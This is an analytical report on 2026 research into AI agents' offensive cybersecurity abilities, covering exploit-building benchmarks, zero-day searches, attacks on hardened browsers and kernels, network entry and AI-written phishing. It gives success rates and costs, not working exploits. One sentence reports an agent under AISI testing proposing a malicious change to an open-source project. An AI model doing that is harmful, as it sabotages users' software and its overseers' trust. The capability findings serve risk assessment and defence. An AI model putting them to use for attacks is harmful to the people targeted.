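The public models' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages, where an agent can follow the relevant code from beginning to end. They made little progress on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript while it runs, which require reasoning about several stages of processing and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds, so the difficulty seems to have come from how much reasoning a flaw required.

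Attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, so it also needs to work the first time. ExploitBench tests for this by running each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and giving credit only if it works every time. Cheng and colleagues report that for one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost always. Lee had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the researcher who wrote the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

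### Hundreds of flaws, with the protections off

V8 is a single, unusually well-defended program, whereas ExploitGym's 898 flaws come from V8, the Linux kernel and a range of ordinary programs. The agent gets more help than in ExploitBench, because it starts with an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds only if it runs code on a remote target it should not be able to control, and it gets no credit for partial progress.

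In the standard version, the agent has two hours and the main protections are off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview here than on ExploitBench, possibly because V8's sandbox, which had stopped it there, was switched off. *ExploitGym* reports that turning the standard protections back on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero.

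These counts leave out attacks that used a different flaw from the one the agent was given. Including them raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36. The stricter count is right for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the looser one better reflects the threat, because a criminal wouldn't care which flaw worked.

A perfect score on ExploitGym is almost certainly impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the evidence, reports an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution, even with protections off. If that is right, Mythos Preview solved about a quarter of the solvable tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.4%, solved about 60% to 70% of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used an updated set of 869 tasks and limited tokens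 instead of time.

### From a published fix to an exploit

Both benchmarks describe the flaw to the agent. In practice, attackers often learn about an n-day by comparing the software before and after the update that fixes it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could do this.

The test began with 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser. For each one, the agent got the source code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had three attempts of up to 3 million tokens each to trigger the flaw. If it succeeded, it had three more attempts, with the same limit, to turn the crash into code execution.

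Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for 8. Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the study, triggered 11 but built working exploits for only 2. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one exploit each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

The second experiment was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. Xiao and colleagues gave the agents 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, as compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. Each fix repaired a flaw that could let someone who already has an ordinary account take full control of the machine. In the Harrow attack, taking control this way would be the step after initial access.

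| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | Triggered the flaw | Took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

Triggering the 18 flaws cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The second stage therefore cost about 16 times as much per success, even for the one model that could do it.

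Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Such ratings are based on how hard a flaw is for human experts to exploit, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change.

Opus 4.8 tried to exploit each Windows flaw three times and never took full control in 63 runs. By the method in the previous section, that puts its average success rate below about 5%. The limit for any single flaw is much looser, because three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. In several runs, Opus 4.8 gained most of the separate abilities that a full exploit needs but couldn't combine them, which suggests that a little more help or a longer run might have been enough in some cases.

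The Firefox comparison is weaker evidence that the older models lacked the ability, because they may have needed more than the 3 million tokens they were allowed. That limit is small compared with the 50 million that AISI allows on its puzzles, or the 30 million per run in Heelan's experiments with the much simpler QuickJS engine.

Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Mythos Preview is exceptional. Automatic checks make outright error less likely. On Windows, for example, testers rebuilt each exploit and ran it on a fresh machine. Epoch AI, an outside group, reached a similar view of the model by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

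### What a successful test exploit still lacks

ExploitBench and the Firefox experiment both ran the JavaScript engine by itself, without the further protections of a complete browser. Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in V8 to taking over a single browser tab. To control the whole computer, an attacker would generally need to break out of the tab as well. OpenAI's test with recent flaws does include official Chrome releases for Linux.

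Lee and Brumley name two more things their benchmark doesn't measure. One is turning a demonstration into something an attacker can use, which includes getting past security software and keeping access afterwards. The other is whether the exploit still works when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the target is running. In the tests, the agent always had a copy of the version it had to attack. Harrow's attackers could buy the same remote-access product and still guess wrong about which update Harrow had installed.

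### Whether bigger budgets would have got the older models through

The public models of early 2026 seem to have failed to get through V8's sandbox because they weren't capable enough. Mythos Preview, a better model, got through with the same tools and the same 300 turns. But the older models might also have succeeded with longer runs or better software around them.

Lee and Brumley argue that the turn limit wasn't the problem, because most failed runs would then have used all 300 turns, and instead they stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. But an agent that gives up early may still have had more to find. They also argue that more turns would soon stop helping, because each new capability took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. Yet their averages for Mythos Preview rise much more slowly, from 63 turns to reach the flawed code to 139 for control inside the sandbox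 and 206 for control outside it.

The 300-turn limit didn't equalize spending, either. A run with Mythos Preview cost seven times as much as one with Opus 4.7, whether because its tokens cost more or because it used more of them. Equal spending would have bought seven Opus 4.7 runs for each Mythos Preview run. This probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since none of Opus 4.7's 123 runs got out of the sandbox, but the published results aren't enough to confirm that.

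Their experiments with prompts and tools are better evidence for their view. Urging GPT-5.5 to continue raised the number of flaws it used to gain control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but the number it used to get outside fell from two to one. For Opus 4.7, that second number rose from none to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the prompts, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, made GPT-5.5 cheaper to run and helped it achieve code execution on one flaw, where it had almost succeeded before. That run cost $17.80. Mythos Preview had exploited the flaw in all three of its runs, at a median cost of $43.

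All of this happened within a limit of 300 turns. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) raised the limit to 2,000 and tested two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It found that a higher limit does little by itself, because more than 90% of runs ended when the agent decided to stop. Kang and colleagues then had the software tell the agent to continue each time it stopped, and summarize its history whenever the history grew too long.

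In their summaries, the agents often declared that some capability was impossible, and an agent restarted from such a summary tended to give up sooner. Yet in more than 10% of the cases where a model made this judgment, it gained the capability later in the same run. The best version of Kang and colleagues' method also had the agents record these judgments as unproven, and it restarted an agent from a summary once the agent began trying to stop too often.

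On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited, MiMo's score rose from 32.4% with no intervention to 53.3% with simple continuation and 67.0% with the full method. The score is the average share of the 16 capabilities gained over three runs, not the share of flaws exploited. Only nine of the 16 capabilities can be gained without leaving the sandbox, so a model that never got outside could score at most 56%. To average 67%, MiMo must have gained at least one capability outside the sandbox on at least six of the 21 flaws.

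That result seriously weakens the idea that no model weaker than Mythos Preview could get past the sandbox. MiMo's unaided score did not indicate that it could get this far, and a tester who had seen only that score would have thought MiMo had reached its limit when it had actually given up.

Longer runs had diminishing returns. With simple continuation, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about four in ten of its responses were attempts to stop. DeepSeek also gained about half as much on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit as on the 21 it had exploited. Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on all 21 in runs of 300 turns, while MiMo fell well short of that in runs of 2,000 turns.

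Scores on ExploitGym also depend heavily on the conditions. GPT-5.5's 120 successes in two hours come to 13%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI later gave figures of 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Longer runs probably explain some of the rise from 13% to 25.95%, although the set of tasks may also have changed. The reason for GPT-5.5-Cyber's higher score is less clear, because it may differ from GPT-5.5 in its training, in how often it refuses, or in both.

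OpenAI's test with recent flaws allows the most direct comparison between relaxing the limits and changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with the usual 300 turns, a figure OpenAI calls an artifact of the limit. Looser limits raised Sol's score to 11.5%, about double, but the newer model, Astra, scored 39.0%, more than three times as high.

The newer model therefore seems to have mattered more than the budget, at least for reaching code execution. It is less clear that the public models of early 2026 would have failed on any budget, because neither Lee and Brumley nor Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 runs of 2,000 turns. The question also matters somewhat less in practice now, because Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically for cyber tasks, scored 70% on ExploitBench. An attacker stuck at this step in spring could have got further by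 autumn just by switching to a newer general-purpose model, provided that its safeguards allowed the request.

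## Finding new flaws, from ordinary software to fully hardened products

The tests in the previous section gave the agent a flaw or its fix to work from. If Harrow Pumps had updated its remote-access server on time, the criminals would have needed a zero-day in it. Agents now find zero-days in large numbers, and they find more when someone pays for more searching. But many of these flaws are useless for breaking in, and there is less evidence about well-defended products, some of it contradictory.

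### One agent per file

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described a simple way of searching for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw with a demonstration or nothing. To search a large project, the model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the most promising, and a final agent discarded reports that were correct but trivial.

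More spending helps here because the work is easy to divide. Agents that all start from the same place tend to make the same mistakes, so giving them different files at least gets them to look at different code. The search also happens offline, on the searcher's own copy of the program. The main targets were errors in how a program handles memory, and a standard tool can automatically confirm that such a flaw is real. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 such flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, all of them genuine.

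A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. One of them, which cost less than $50, found a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old.

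These searches would have been less useful to a criminal than the totals suggest. The most serious flaw that the thousand runs found in OpenBSD, the 27-year-old one, lets an outsider crash a machine but not control it. Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from the computer they run on, but it couldn't build a working exploit. It succeeded with FreeBSD, another operating system, writing an exploit that gives an outsider full control without logging in. So a $20,000 search will usually find some flaws, but Harrow's attackers need one with the right effect in one particular product, and finding that could cost far more.

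### A better model or a bigger budget

After the April announcement, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations then rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further because flaws take time to enter public records.

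The new model may not account for the whole increase, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. Epoch AI could not test this with a benchmark, because it knew of none that measured the discovery of flaws in source code and was still hard enough to distinguish between the leading models.

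Some evidence suggests that older or smaller models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, but the difference matters less when a cheap agent can examine every file in turn. False alarms remain a problem, because a small model that flags the real flaw along with hundreds of harmless passages is useful only if something can sort its reports automatically. For flaws that the small models did not recognize, antirez's objection still holds, and running those models more often may not help.

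The second piece of evidence is curl, a library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have. That may be right, but curl is a weak test of the difference between models, because even a much better model would have found little if few flaws were left.

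A fairer comparison gives an old and a new model the same number of tries at the same code. Carlini and colleagues did this with about a thousand open-source projects, running each model once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs. They graded each crash on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the bottom two grades, a handful in the third and fourth, and ten cases of full control, all in fully patched software.

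The new model caused a little over twice as many crashes as the older ones, and it took full control in ten cases, which they never did. Each model had the same number of runs, but the new model's runs may have cost more. On ExploitBench, a run with Mythos Preview cost seven times as much as one with Opus 4.7. If the ratio was similar here, the same money spent on an older model might have produced as many crashes, but it is much less likely to have produced ten cases of full control. This fits Epoch AI's overall view that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Human experts who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

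The results for Firefox differ from those for curl. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had access to Mythos Preview from the spring and considered it as good as elite human researchers. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. So Firefox still had serious flaws in autumn after a strong model had searched it in spring, although some of the 81 may have been in code written since. OpenAI's spending isn't known, so again we can't tell how much of the result was due to the model and how much to the budget.

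### Real products with nothing planted

Finding any flaw in any of a thousand projects is easier than reaching a set goal in one particular product. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test of the second task. Each challenge specifies a real system, an objective and a starting position, which includes the agent's tools, information and budget. The systems include phones, routers, databases, browsers and programs that process uploaded files. In one challenge, the agent starts as a phone app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. In another, it has to build a web page that runs the agent's code when a browser opens it. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can get only by achieving the objective.

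GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the results by the difficulty it had predicted for each challenge.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Not all of the 86 successes are zero-days, because some challenges use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw and test only whether the agent can exploit it. Other cases fall between known and unknown. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which the model noticed that developers had added a fix to a project's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The model worked out what the fix was for and had a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the corrected version four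 days later. When the model built its exploit, anyone who read the code changes could have learned of the flaw, but ordinary users could not yet install the fix.

The successes also differ greatly in seriousness. One of GPT-6 Astra's zero-days lets anyone who can reach a widely used database server over the network run commands on it, which could give the criminals a way into Harrow. Another would be only a nuisance, because it lets a phone app that already has permission to read text messages change or delete them.

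Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular makes the predictions before any model attempts a challenge, using features such as the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, how many flaws it has had, the strength of its protections and the likely number of steps. It expects errors like these and later corrects its estimates using the solutions that models find. The bands in the table and the label "Elite" are the original predictions.

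The same model can also score differently on different versions of the suite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier version and 15% in the later one. The challenges had changed, and flaws become easier to exploit once information about them is public. Irregular therefore warns against comparing results from different versions, or even from the same version at different times. Its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol used the same version for both models.

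Only relative costs are public. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a success with that model cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over all of Irregular's tests and assuming the same price per token. A success with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same as one with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

### A browser with one barrier removed

In the browser success mentioned in the first section, GPT-6 Astra completed only half of a break-in. It used a new flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code inside the process handling the web page, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines that process. Against an ordinary browser, the agent would have needed a second flaw, in the sandbox or the operating system beneath it, to read the user's files or start other programs.

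If an agent can take over the engine in 40% of attempts and then escape in 5% of those, it completes the attack in 2% of attempts. A test of the first stage alone would overstate the attack's success rate by a factor of 20. The test also couldn't show that GPT-6 Astra was incapable of the second stage, because the agent never had to attempt it.

### Seven unsolved challenges

The zero in the table's last row is the most obvious candidate for a capability wall in finding new flaws. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The evidence is slight, because the Elite band contained only seven challenges, according to OpenAI's system card.

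If these seven Elite challenges had been no harder for GPT-6 Astra than the Hard ones, it would still have failed them all about 3% of the time, so they probably are harder for it. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower success rate on Hard challenges, so it would have failed all seven 27% of the time, and its failures are almost no evidence of whether the Elite challenges are harder. GPT-6 Astra's failures also don't prove that it could never solve a challenge of this sort. If it could solve a third of all such challenges, it would still fail all of a random seven about 6% of the time.

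Irregular's assessment omits the number of attempts, which matters a great deal here. With one attempt at each challenge, the usual 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 35%. With ten attempts at each, it would be about 4%. The assessment also leaves out the limits on tokens and time, the products in the Elite band, and whether GPT-6 Astra was still making progress when its runs ended. Irregular does collect evidence of progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a test phone, and if that name turns up in the reasoning of an agent confined to the phone's browser, the agent has probably reached something it shouldn't have. Evidence of this kind from the Elite runs would best show whether GPT-6 Astra was close to succeeding or stuck at the start.

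Some of the seven challenges may also be impossible, since nobody planted a flaw in any of them. FrontierCyber includes very demanding tasks, such as sending a text message to a phone and, from that alone, gaining access that survives a restart. A task like that plausibly belongs in the Elite band, and an agent could complete most of the steps and still score zero.

Failure at one unpublished budget can't show that models would fail at any budget. Near-zero scores can also become outdated within months. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored close to zero on the hardest of its private puzzles until mid-2025, then about 60% by late autumn that year. Irregular credits both better models and better software around them. Those were isolated puzzles, so this doesn't show that scores on the Elite challenges will rise too.

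### Hardened products that have fallen

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in the same month as the Elite result, suggest the opposite. Its experts had the model look for flaws in a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system kernel. The agent had the source code, web access and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents at once. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the search.

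Against the browser, the agent found several new flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the confinement and ran commands on the underlying computer. This took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked the agent to adapt the attack to the official stable release. After another 12 hours it succeeded, producing the complete attack that was missing from Irregular's browser result.

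The agent needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's announcement said that the model had combined multiple flaws, but the system card, published two days later, says that it found several and used one. The outcome is the same, but using one flaw is simpler than chaining several.

The two sets of results are compatible because they came from different targets and probably from very different amounts of effort. If all 64 helpers had worked throughout, the browser attack would have taken about 2,600 agent-hours. The true figure is surely lower, but could still be far more than a benchmark allows for each of 226 challenges. Irregular's agents also had no access to the public internet. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have failed the Elite challenges because its search was shorter, the targets were harder, or both. Whatever the reason,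 its failure no longer supports the general claim that AI agents can't break into fully hardened products.

OpenAI does not say how many products the model attacked without success, so we can't calculate a success rate from the two successes. It reports hours but no cost, and it withholds the products' names while their makers fix the flaws. Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that success was far from routine. OpenAI set 22 challenges based on software similar to what it uses to contain its own agents, and nearly all of the flaws involved were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra broke four of the five systems for running code but only five of the 14 programs for reading files, even though it had the source code for all of them.

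Anthropic had made similar claims months earlier. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. In one case it combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic gave few details because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each reported a complete browser escape.

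*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, which rates the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level GPT-6 Astra was the first to receive. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, and Mythos 5.2 is better than 5.1 at finding vulnerabilities. These ratings and averages make further successes against hardened products likely, but they don't show which products have been compromised or how much it cost. The Elite zero applies to GPT-6 Astra as it was in September.

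AISI's Zero Energy range tests a different kind of hardening, which lies mainly in how a company's network is arranged. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had gone through a security design review. GPT-6.2 Astra still took it over in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which solved no Elite challenge, completed 11 runs, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The agents had the head start described in the first section and faced no defenders, but AISI had still expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five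 hours* (2026). AISI, like Irregular, thus seems to have trouble predicting what agents will find difficult.

Both of OpenAI's successes against hardened products also had preconditions. The browser attack works only if somebody opens the attacker's file, and the operating-system attack works only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. Harrow's criminals could have both exploits and still be outside the network, looking for an employee who will open their file or a server that accepts connections from strangers.

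## Getting into a network from outside

Most intruders get into a company by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system, signing in with a stolen or guessed password, or deceiving an employee. Agents often succeed against internet-facing systems when the flaw is public and an exploit already exists. They can also write deceptive emails for a few cents each. There is much less evidence on how agents would get a working password, or on how often a deceived person lets an intruder in.

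### What each way in asks of an agent

To break in through an exposed system, an agent has to find out which of the target's machines accept outside connections, what software they run and whether any of it has an exploitable flaw. It can do this without human help and check whether it succeeded, and the attacker can test the exploit on a copy first. This route therefore nearly meets Heelan's conditions for a task that depends only on the number of tokens used, although the agent still has to do reconnaissance on the live target.

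Using a stolen password takes little skill, but getting one that still works is hard. Attackers often buy them from other criminals, which takes money and contacts but little computation. An agent could instead generate a million likely passwords, but many sign-in pages lock an account after a few wrong guesses.

Deception takes a persuasive message or conversation, which language models produce easily, and then an action by another person, which is an outside constraint.

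Rarer routes include putting malicious code into software that the target will install. In July, AISI found that an agent it was testing had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

### The missing first step in AISI's ranges

AISI's ranges provide some of the best public evidence on multi-step attacks, but almost none on getting into a network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI gave the model access in its April test, and AISI's later comparison of open and closed models also began after initial access. In Zero Energy, the set-up error gave the agents a foothold inside the network. AISI plans to test entry from outside separately.

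Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that a leading model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself, including initial access. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject. Even if the claim is right, a demonstration shows only that entry is possible. Measuring how often entry succeeds would take many attempts against different targets.

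### Agents exploit flaws more easily than they find them

*AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026 by a group at Fudan University, starts from outside. In its web tasks, the agent gets only an application's address and has to find and exploit as many flaws as it can. The tasks use 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities: 56 that were already public, 18 zero-days, and 36 that the testers planted. A separate set of tasks covers eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines.

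The best of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex tool, solved an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With the most detailed hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The network tasks also begin with a break-in, usually through an exposed service, and allowed more than three times as many steps, so the lower web scores don't show that getting in is harder than moving around inside.

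On the web tasks, agents failed mainly because they never reached the flawed part of the application. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. Most agents improved considerably when the testers told them which pages contained flaws. Also telling them what kind of flaw to look for produced a smaller further improvement.

Other tests show the same gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. The agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when given accurate descriptions, but found only about 50% on their own. The gap was much wider for older models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of known flaws with a description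 and 7% without one.

The 16.1% also understates the danger to a single company, because an intruder doesn't need to find every flaw in an application. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws, including at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. Some types of flaw in the test don't give an intruder a way in, though, because they only reveal information or let one user interfere with another.

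### Why these failures are not capability walls

*AgentCyberRange* limited agents to 150 steps on web tasks, 500 on network tasks and two hours on either, so its results show only what agents failed to do within those limits. Repeated attempts helped. GPT-5.5's three attempts together solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks, and 14 of the 31 web flaws it found turned up in only one attempt.

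GPT-5.5's runs on the web tasks lasted 28 minutes on average, so the two-hour limit probably mattered little. The agents either ran out of steps or decided they had finished. Kang and colleagues found that agents building exploits usually stopped by choice and achieved more when the software prompted them to continue. Nobody has published the same experiment for these web tasks, so it is unclear how much such prompting would raise the score.

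The figures are also dated. GPT-5.5 came out in the spring, and *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) found in July that newer models did substantially better at this kind of work when run with the same surrounding software.

### Why another test reported 69.3%

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tested 19 models on 300 test servers. Each agent received only a server's address and some standard security tools, including Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest success rate, 69.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 came close behind. The weakest model succeeded on about 11%.

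The two studies used very different tasks. Several researchers worked on both, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from one laboratory being more generous than another.

| | *AgentCyberRange*, web tasks | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 110, about half already public | 30, all public |
| Goal | Find and exploit as many as possible | Take control of a server through its one known flaw |
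| Limits per attempt | 150 steps, two hours | 40 steps, 40 minutes |
| Best average over three attempts | 16.1% | – |
| Best result counting any success in three | 28.2% | 69.3% |

Scoring explains part of the gap, since Luo and colleagues counted a server as solved if any of three attempts worked. When both tests are scored that way, their success rate is 69.3%, against 28.2% for the other test. The rest of the gap is there because their task was easier. Each server ran one vulnerable program and either one or three safe ones, and the agent often had only to identify the vulnerable program and choose the right exploit from the toolkit. Adding more safe programs barely affected the best models. Larger budgets or better models can't explain the higher scores, because Luo and colleagues' test had the smaller budget and used models from 2025 or earlier.

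The 300 servers also contained only 30 different flaws. Each flaw appeared on ten servers, alongside different safe programs. A model that can exploit a flaw on one of the ten will probably manage it on most of the others, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300. Choosing a few different flaws could have changed the score noticeably.

Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to inadequate tools and 42% to agents using the tools badly. In some cases, the toolkit had no exploit for the flaw, though a stronger agent might be able to write one itself. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 failed to break into one machine with Metasploit, then succeeded on another attempt by writing its own exploit.

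Every server in the test had a serious known flaw, so the 69.3% doesn't measure an agent's chance of breaking into an ordinary company. It is better evidence about companies that have left such a flaw exposed, as Harrow Pumps did when it fell three weeks behind on its updates. Attackers can also search for those companies cheaply. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* cites an agent called RapidPen that broke into 60% of a set of practice machines at 30 to 60 cents a run, or at most a dollar per success. If only one company in a hundred had a server that weak, and the agent broke into 60% of those, trying every company at 60 cents each would cost about $100 per break-in.

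### Passwords

The public tests rarely cover stolen or guessed passwords. Only six of the 110 web flaws in *AgentCyberRange* were weak passwords. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that its agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs against seven old network services, including nine of ten against a remote-login service. But for password guessing, the agent had a short list that contained the correct password. The result therefore shows that it could use a password it had, which is easier than obtaining one.

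For an attacker who buys a working password for Harrow's remote-access server, what matters is whether the password alone is enough to sign in.

### What phishing studies measure

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal something or do something harmful, and spear phishing tailors those messages to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI-written emails with some human help. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. This makes the study weak evidence that automated emails work exactly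 as well as an expert's, though it is still good evidence that they can work.

The largest study to compare personalized emails by AI and by people found much lower rates. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included 7,741 employees of a German university in a phishing exercise. A program looked up each target's email address with a search engine and downloaded the top results. Small language models, running on the researchers' own hardware, then turned these pages into a profile of the target and wrote an email based on it. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails, spending seven minutes on each.

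| Email | Number sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization nearly tripled the click rate. The effect was probably smaller, because only employees with public information online received personalized emails, and these employees were also more likely than others to click on generic ones. Their click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup and the email. Among comparable employees, personalization seems to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

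The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different groups of people. The university had warned its staff of the exercise, and even the generic emails there got only about a third as many clicks as the control emails in the smaller study. Czybik and colleagues also expect stronger models to do better than theirs. But they had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through. This may have made little difference, since the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them on the attack emails.

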